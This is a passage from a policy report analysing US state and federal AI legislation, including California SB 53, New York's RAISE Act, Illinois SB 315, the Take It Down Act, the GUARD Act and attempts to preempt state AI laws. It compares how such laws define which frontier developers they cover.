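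Newsom was right that size is a poor proxy for danger, but that is a reason to cover some small models as well, not to leave the large ones uncovered, as the veto did. Wiener said that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers," according to Legal Dive. Newsom was open to state regulation. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an unusually strong reason to worry about driving them away.

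### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that academics including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would lead a study of the risks of frontier models. The resulting report emphasized transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto.

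SB 53 still sorts developers by size. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the training-cost test with a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The legislature conceded Newsom's point in its findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law.

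SB 53 differs from SB 1047 much more in the duties it imposes than in whom it covers. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that commits to little in its framework has little to comply with, although customers and critics can read what it committed to. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down a model or control copies of it, so an open-weight developer can publish a model if it also publishes the required report.

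Frontier developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report it. But the law's fines apply only to large frontier developers, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the line.

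An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits starting in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

New York began with a stricter bill but ended up with almost the same law as California. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It also used SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the text with California's and adopted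 California's definition of who is covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final text published by the New York State Senate repeats almost verbatim a sentence from SB 53 about the legislature's intent.

From January 2027, New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and made a payment toward the state's costs (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

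Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

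The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is strict enough to make the model safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The audit is still useful, because without one the public has only the company's word that it does what it promised.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
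|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; lower tests for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
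| New York RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Published safety protocols, disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | SB 53's main duties, yearly disclosure statement, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Five ways to draw the line

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complicated that judgment is, and whether outsiders can check it. These questions are useful for judging any test of who is covered, along with how well the test corresponds to danger.

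A compute threshold does well on most of them. Developers can calculate their total before training, and outsiders can roughly estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. The threshold spares universities, hobbyists and nearly all start-ups but misses the small, specialized models that worried Newsom. Biden's executive order addressed one such case with a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but none of the three state laws copied it.

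As technology improves, a fixed compute threshold also misses some of the abilities the law was meant to address and covers more and more ordinary developers. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would allow smaller companies to reach 10^26 operations with models that were no longer remarkable. SB 1047 would have let a state agency correct the threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the department can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature has to pass.

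SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training toward the total number of operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. But a company qualifies as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computation. The law therefore doesn't cover a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model, or a company that cheaply removes the safeguards from one.

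The effect of a training-cost test changes differently over time, because SB 1047 required a model to meet both the compute test and the cost test. On the same chip, which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour the run costs $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. At $1 an hour the same run would cost $69 million and fall outside the bill, and the developer could go up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. As computing gets cheaper, the cost test protects newcomers but also exempts larger and larger models. Cost is also harder for outsiders to check. SB 1047 relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate, but the estimate had to use market prices, so a company that owned its chips could not claim a lower internal cost.

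Revenue is the easiest figure to verify, since companies already keep accounts, and more efficient training does not change it. But a revenue threshold exempts any company with low sales from heavy duties, including a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model. It also takes effect late, since a developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 does not become "large" until 2029. And because revenue need not come from AI, the threshold can cover the wrong organization. Many big universities take in more than $500 million a year, so one that trained a frontier model could have the same duties as OpenAI.

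A test based on development spending would count the cost of researchers, data and failed experiments as well as the final training run. It would exempt small laboratories but cover well-funded start-ups that a revenue test misses. It should also stay useful longer than a test based on training cost, because a company that trains more efficiently will often spend the savings on more research. But deciding what to count is difficult, since a carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software that has nothing to do with frontier models. Outsiders also cannot easily inspect a private company's books. And a spending test would miss a developer that achieves a dangerous ability cheaply by building on someone else's work.

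Measured capability is the test closest to what legislators care about. A law based on it could exempt a very large but harmless model and cover a small, dangerous one. The first version of SB 1047 relied heavily on this test. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, developers would have had to determine whether they could reasonably believe that a model had no hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications.

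A capability test does not become obsolete when training gets more efficient, but it misses any danger that nobody thought to measure, and examiners must keep writing new tests as models improve. Testing also brings back the fixed-cost problem, since a small developer might have to pay for expensive tests just to learn that it was exempt. A developer that tests its own model also has a reason not to test it too thoroughly.

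California and Illinois use compute and revenue to determine which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, and each of those developers then sets its own capability thresholds in its framework. This order is sensible because it puts the cost of testing on companies that can afford it. Its weakness is that the companies choose the thresholds. Congress could keep the order but have someone else set the thresholds. To cover well-funded newcomers, it would also do better to pair compute with development spending than with revenue, provided it can define that spending clearly.

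### A Republican bill in Utah

In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who later spoke on the December panel, introduced a similar bill, HB 286. The substitute text in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and placed most duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue. It set fines of $1 million, rising to $3 million. It also exempted universities that used frontier models only for academic research, which removed the oddity in the revenue test.

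Fiefia also added a child safety provision, which would have required large frontier developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. This broadened the bill's appeal beyond people who worry about catastrophes, and it addressed a harm that many parents find easier to picture than a biological attack.

A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) approved the substitute on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Since Fiefia could have rewritten a clause the administration disliked, the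 word "unfixable" suggests that it objected to any state regulation of frontier developers.

The bill died within a month. Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the state senate, but the legislative history on BillTrack50 (2026) shows that it never left the House, which filed it on 6 March among the bills not passed. Broadband Breakfast may have confused it with another of Fiefia's AI bills, on chatbots, which the Senate rejected by 15 votes to 12 a day earlier, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

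KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* blames federal pressure for the defeat of HB 286. That is plausible, but the roll calls in PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026) show that the House had already put the bill on hold on 5 February, a week before the date of the administration's letter. The administration may have objected privately before sending the letter, or the bill may have had other problems.

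After opposing the White House on this issue, Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state senate in June, taking 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting senator. One primary cannot show what voters thought of HB 286, but a federal bill that respects state laws may find more Republican support outside Washington than one would expect from the administration's position.

### What Congress now has to match, keep or displace

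Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a "de facto national compliance standard," because the leading developers will operate in all three states and are unlikely to build separate models for the rest of the country. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation," according to the Springfield Business Journal.

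California and Illinois have both left room for a federal law. California may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least about as strict as its own, but its other duties would still apply. Illinois goes further and would treat a developer that followed an equivalent federal law as complying with the whole state act, but only if the federal law also required independent audits. If Congress passed a law without audits, the Illinois requirement would remain in force unless Congress displaced it expressly or by implication.

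As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would displace the core of all three laws by barring states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. There is a reasonable case for one federal standard: an opinion article published by Fox News (2026) argued that only the federal government has the classified systems and technical expertise needed to test for the most serious risks before release. That argument supports federal testing, but it doesn't justify barring states from requiring a published safety plan.

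The state laws have also changed what happens if Congress does nothing. In 2023, a developer that disliked a federal bill could wait for it to fail and face no frontier safety law. Now, if every federal bill fails, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo yearly audits from January 2028. Those developers therefore have a reason to seek a federal law that overrides the states, and defenders of the state laws have a reason to block any federal law that requires less.

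## The Take It Down Act, an AI bill that passed

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim asks. The Senate passed it without objection and the House by 409 votes to 2. Neither the leading AI developers nor the defenders of state AI laws had much reason to block it. Comparing it with the bills that stalled helps to separate the difficulty of regulating AI from the difficulty of passing any law.

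### What the Act requires

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries." A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. This definition excludes crude cartoons.

To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant published it knowingly and without that adult's consent, and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Act exempts images that show a matter of public concern or something the person chose to expose in public. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the victim is under 18, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must prove a sexual motive or an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime.

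The platform duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host their users' content. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that it was published without his or her consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

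A company has no duty under the Act merely because its model can produce such images. If the company also runs a social network, the 48-hour deadline applies to the network.

Even this bill took two Congresses to pass. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, but it was dropped from the year-end legislative package and lapsed a few weeks later. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reintroduced it, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025. The House passed it on 28 April, with Republicans voting 207 to 2 in favor and Democrats 202 to 0, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025). The criminal provisions took effect when Trump signed the bill, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

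### Why the three aims did not collide

Members of Congress could describe specific victims when they argued for the Take It Down Act. In the House debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record as *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, described a teacher in his district who had used yearbook photos to make explicit AI images of students. Police could not charge the teacher for all of the images because the law did not cover the AI-generated ones. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said he had just met the family of a 16-year-old constituent who died after falling victim to online extortion. Supporters of a bill on catastrophic risk have no identifiable victims to describe, because the disaster they want to prevent has not happened.

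Competition with China never came up in that debate, and it is hard to see how it could have. An American developer could comply with the whole Act, including the requirement to remove images within 48 hours, without delaying a training run or a model release.

The Act also left state laws in place. At least 45 states have their own laws on intimate deepfakes, according to TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law*. The federal statute has no general preemption clause, and its criminal part expressly preserves other relevant laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Protect Teenagers from Online Image Abuse* (2025) described it as a national minimum level of protection, as floor preemption is meant to provide. Supporters of strict state laws could therefore vote for the Act without giving up those laws.

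The Act could have caused a dispute over fairness to small companies. It has no size threshold, so a hobby forum with one volunteer moderator has the same 48 hours to comply as Instagram. This is the fixed-cost problem again, because the forum's owner can't hire staff to work overnight. But nobody raised it on the House floor, where María Elvira Salazar, the Florida Republican who sponsored the House bill, addressed her warnings to Snapchat, Instagram and TikTok. The aims did not conflict here partly because nobody spoke up for the firms that would bear the heaviest burden for their size.

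Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns an ordinary photo of a person into a nude one, shows that regulating the tool instead of the offender can draw a constitutional challenge. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned both the apps and the company but thought the lawsuit was right because the law was far too broad. The Take It Down Act avoided such a challenge by not regulating the tools. They are popular: Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of 483 million downloads of such apps by April 2026.

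### The objections, and why they did not stop it

Critics feared that platforms would remove lawful images to be safe. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) noted their complaint that a user whose post disappears has no way to challenge the platform's good-faith decision. The Act does give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful images. If a platform saw only a 10 percent chance that a request was justified, and the FTC fined every failure at the maximum rate, leaving the image up would carry an expected fine of about $5,300. Removing it would cost almost nothing, since few users would sue over a deleted picture and the Act shields good-faith removals of images that appear unlawful.

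End-to-end encryption was a harder technical problem because only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the provider cannot find an image to delete it. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, warned in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2024) that providers might have to weaken their encryption to comply. He was speaking about an earlier version of the bill, but the risk remains because the Act exempts email but not private messaging. The FTC's guidance lists messaging services among the platforms the law covers, according to Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance*.

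The remaining objection was that the FTC can choose whom to pursue. Wyden promised to hold the agency accountable if it unfairly targeted encrypted services. Other critics took Trump's remark that he would use the law himself as a threat to censor his opponents. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called the bill "ripe for abuse" (Caldwell, 2025, *House OKs Anti-‘Revenge Porn’ Bill Backed by Melania Trump*).

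Wyden could have forced the Senate to take the slow route in 2024 by objecting to unanimous consent. He didn't, because he supported punishing offenders and thought the flaws in the removal system were "solvable." Many critics outside Congress took a similar view. Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) quoted one who called the bill "half-right." Critics who argue for better drafting will find it hard to stop a bill whose supporters have brought grieving families.

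Melania Trump also campaigned for the bill, and Speaker Johnson's office (2025) called her leadership "instrumental." Her support gave Republicans a reason to back a new duty on technology companies, and Democrats had helped write the bill. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the companies it would regulate also endorsed it.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The first conviction under the Act came on 7 April 2026, when James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated images between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article *Melania Trump hails first conviction in US under Take It Down Act*. The Act took effect only in the last weeks of that period.

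In September, Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge had sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Since the Act's maximum is two or three years per offense, his other crimes probably account for most of the sentence. The case shows that prosecutors can use the law, but it is weak evidence that they needed it to imprison him. A better test would be a defendant who published forgeries but committed no other crimes. The Justice Department has also brought a criminal action over websites that allegedly published such forgeries, and seized their domain names.

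FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, X and others before the deadline and promised to "vigorously enforce" the Act. When the duty began, the agency sent warning letters to websites it did not name, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). Newsroom America put the number at a dozen. Without the names, outsiders can't judge whether the agency has treated the president's friends and critics alike. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

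Nobody yet knows how often platforms remove lawful images, partly because the Act does not require them to publish the number of requests they receive or reject. The Act also does not define a "valid" request, so a platform may not know whether it has to check a complaint or only confirm that the form is complete.

A more surprising gap is that the Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously, does not clearly require platforms to remove AI-generated images. The criminal part distinguishes real images from digital forgeries, but the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions." The Congressional Research Service warned that a court might conclude that the removal part does not cover forgeries. It also gave reasons for the opposite reading, which seems better because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

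### The GUARD Act

Sympathy for victims was not enough to get the GUARD Act passed easily. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in October 2025 to keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Reason magazine thought it the most likely of the pending AI bills to become law and counted 12 cosponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, in front of parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots.

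The bill left committee without a date for a floor vote, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), and the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. Its House companion, from Blake Moore (R-Utah) and Valerie Foushee (D-North Carolina), still needed a committee markup when The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* described it. Both versions will lapse in January unless Congress enacts one first.

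Much of the difficulty comes from age verification. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to act when a victim complains, while the GUARD Act would require companion providers to check the age of every user, including adults who have harmed nobody. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the GUARD Act in committee but worried about the security of the data companies would collect. Reason noted that AU10TIX, a verification company used by TikTok, Uber and X, had left personal data exposed for more than a year.

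The committee tried to meet these objections by limiting age checks to companion chatbots. It also dropped a clause that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, and it let companies rely on age information already held by a bank, an app store or a device's operating system. Relying on that information could spare a start-up from building its own age-check system, but the start-up would then depend on some of the largest technology companies to verify its customers' ages.

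The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill even after these changes. Hawley complained in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry." He has an interest in blaming the industry, and his colleagues have also slowed the bill by preferring different designs.

Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in committee but had introduced a competing bill that week, based on family accounts that parents manage. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced another bill in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a fourth a month later, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion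 chatbots* (2026). The House and Senate also disagree. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* described a clash between four child-safety measures that a Senate committee had advanced and a House package that several senators called "toothless."

The GUARD Act addresses harm to specific victims, has support from both parties and has no obvious connection to China, but it places its duties on AI providers. Those duties were enough to draw industry opposition and a dispute over method. The delay does not prove that the bill will fail, since the Take It Down Act also had to start again in a new Congress before it passed.

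### Do narrow laws lead to a comprehensive one?

Supporters of the step-by-step approach can point to the bills that followed the Take It Down Act. The Senate has since passed the DEFIANCE Act and the ENFORCE Act, which would punish AI-generated child sexual abuse material as severely as real imagery. In June 2026 its Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would make platforms remove AI-generated likenesses of people who had not licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Each bill gives members practice working together on AI. Hawley and Blumenthal, who lead the GUARD Act, also sponsor the bill to require federal evaluation of frontier models. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, told the House that the Take It Down Act was "just one piece of a broader fight," though she was talking about the abuse of women and children rather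 than frontier AI rules.

The opposite view is that narrow laws relieve the pressure for a comprehensive one. A member who has voted to protect children from deepfakes can tell voters that Congress has acted on AI. Narrow laws may also use up the provisions that would attract votes to a comprehensive bill. If Congress enacts chatbot rules separately, the drafters of a federal frontier AI bill lose the kind of broadly popular provision that Doug Fiefia added to his bill in Utah.

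There is little evidence so far that the pressure has eased. Within weeks of the Act's signing, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and demands for a federal safety law grew through 2026. But the case for gradual progress is weak too, because the follow-on bills mostly deal with images, likenesses and children. Congress could pass many more bills like these without deciding who counts as a frontier developer, who should audit those developers, or which state safety laws should stay in force.

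Narrow measures would probably help a comprehensive law more if Congress included them in the same bill than if it passed them first. Combining them would restore the kind of bargain that Obernolte and Trahan broke up when they split the Great American AI Act. But a dispute over age verification could then hold up the frontier rules too.

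## The attempts to block state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting any federal AI rules to replace them. Three days earlier, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, a deepfake law that left state laws in place. After the Senate removed the ban on enforcement from the budget bill, the ban's supporters tried again through a defense bill, an executive order, a legislative framework and an FTC policy statement. By late November 2026, none of these had produced a court ruling against a state AI law, though Colorado had weakened its own law while facing a federal lawsuit.

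### The ten-year moratorium

The *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the House text, which would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the House added an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties. A state could still have prosecuted someone for publishing a sexual deepfake but could not have fined a developer for failing to publish a safety plan.

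The two sides disagreed about how much else the ban covered. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that Matt Schruers leads, supported the ban, and its *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) described the target as state rules that single out AI for restrictions. Opponents argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that the wording would also block lawsuits over fraud, wrongful death or a refused insurance claim whenever an AI system was involved. This fear was reasonable because the phrase "automated decision systems" can describe a bank's credit-scoring software as easily as a chatbot.

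House Republicans put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill to avoid cloture in the Senate. They attached it to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems. Under the Byrd rule, a policy without a direct budgetary effect can stay in a reconciliation bill if it is a necessary condition of a provision that has one. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, called it implausible that the department could upgrade its computers only if every state stopped regulating AI for a decade. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, had recommended in 2021 against including a minimum wage increase in a reconciliation bill, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected the increase to have large budgetary effects.

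Ted Cruz, who led the Senate's work on the provision, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) put the program's funding at $42.45 billion, to which the bill would add $500 million. In principle, a state could refuse the money and keep enforcing its laws.

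The parliamentarian approved this design, then reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing. She decided the condition could apply only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

That limit made the threat much weaker. Divided equally among 50 states, the new money comes to $10 million each, compared with $849 million each from the original program. A large state could easily give up $10 million to keep its AI laws. Cruz needed a broad condition to stop the states, but the Byrd rule required a narrow one. However, Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the revised text would probably still put all $42.45 billion at risk, although a court might read it differently.

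### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Republican state officials did a great deal to defeat the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the governors and defended the states' right to regulate AI. Governors also risked losing broadband money. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, so a ban on enforcement would have restricted their own work.

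Conservative and liberal groups joined them. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, named the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress as opponents. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

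The most influential argument came from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Nashville's country music industry had campaigned for her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Blackburn was willing to accept preemption only after Congress had passed its own protections. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she wanted the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law first.

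Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise over the last weekend of June. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including child safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Critics noticed that a state might still be unable to enforce an exempted law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued that almost any costly child safety rule, such as a requirement to check the ages of chatbot users, imposed such a burden.

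Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment after 4 a.m. the next day. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, and even Cruz voted in favor.

The Senate's opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports Cruz's claim that his compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. He may have been too optimistic. Democrats held 47 seats and needed only four Republicans to remove the provision. Once Blackburn had changed sides, Republicans who kept supporting the moratorium would have angered state officials without saving it. The party's leaders also had little reason to fight for it, because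 they needed almost every Republican vote for the tax cuts in the same bill, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50.

The vote shows that senators would not defend a moratorium that gave the public nothing in return. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that any new attempt would probably have to include substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

### The defense bill and the executive order

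By November 2025 Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were supporting another moratorium, either in the annual defense bill or by executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the bill could have included an outright ban instead of a condition on grants. But supporters would have needed Democratic votes for cloture. Congress passed the bill without the moratorium.

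Trump had already signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, six days before the Senate's final vote on the defense bill. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It also had to declare states with laws on the list ineligible for BEAD money not meant for building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether to require states to promise not to enforce such laws while receiving certain grants.

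A president can give these instructions to federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The second argument is weak against state frontier safety laws because Congress has not passed a frontier safety statute for them to conflict with.

The order also suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023. It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms that had to change their methods were in other states. A California rule that applies equally to developers in California and Texas would be difficult to attack on this ground alone.

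The threat to withhold money also has limits. Agencies need authority from Congress to attach conditions to grants, and the order applies the broadband condition only as far as federal law allows. A state that lost money could point out that the Senate had removed a similar condition five months earlier. Still, a governor might rather change a law than spend years in court to recover a grant.

The order says that the legislative proposal Trump told his advisers to write should leave in place state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

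### The White House framework of March 2026

Trump's advisers published their proposal, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March 2026. They asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. As Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) explain in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the framework has no legal force. It was also not attached to any bill.

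States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could still decide where companies build data centers and how state agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, so the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would end. They also could not penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

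These principles can conflict. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write letters to retirees, and a state sues the chatbot's developer under its general fraud law. The framework would preserve the state's power to prevent fraud but bar it from penalizing developers for other people's crimes. Congress would have to choose between the two principles or leave the choice to judges.

The framework offers little in return on frontier safety. National security agencies would need enough technical skill to understand frontier models and would plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers. Developers would not have to publish safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

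Its section on children is more demanding. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to establish users' ages, for example by asking parents, and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. This partly answers Blackburn's objection to the moratorium, but it does not address the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### The FTC's theory and the Colorado law

Trump's order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The deadline was 11 March, but the commission did not publish a draft until July. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its main example and called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal rules, meaning that the state law gives way even though Congress never expressly overrode it.

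Under this theory, AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers. Colorado could hold a company liable if its system produced discriminatory results, so the company might adjust the system's answers to avoid liability. If it did not tell customers, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving them, and complying with state law would not be a defense.

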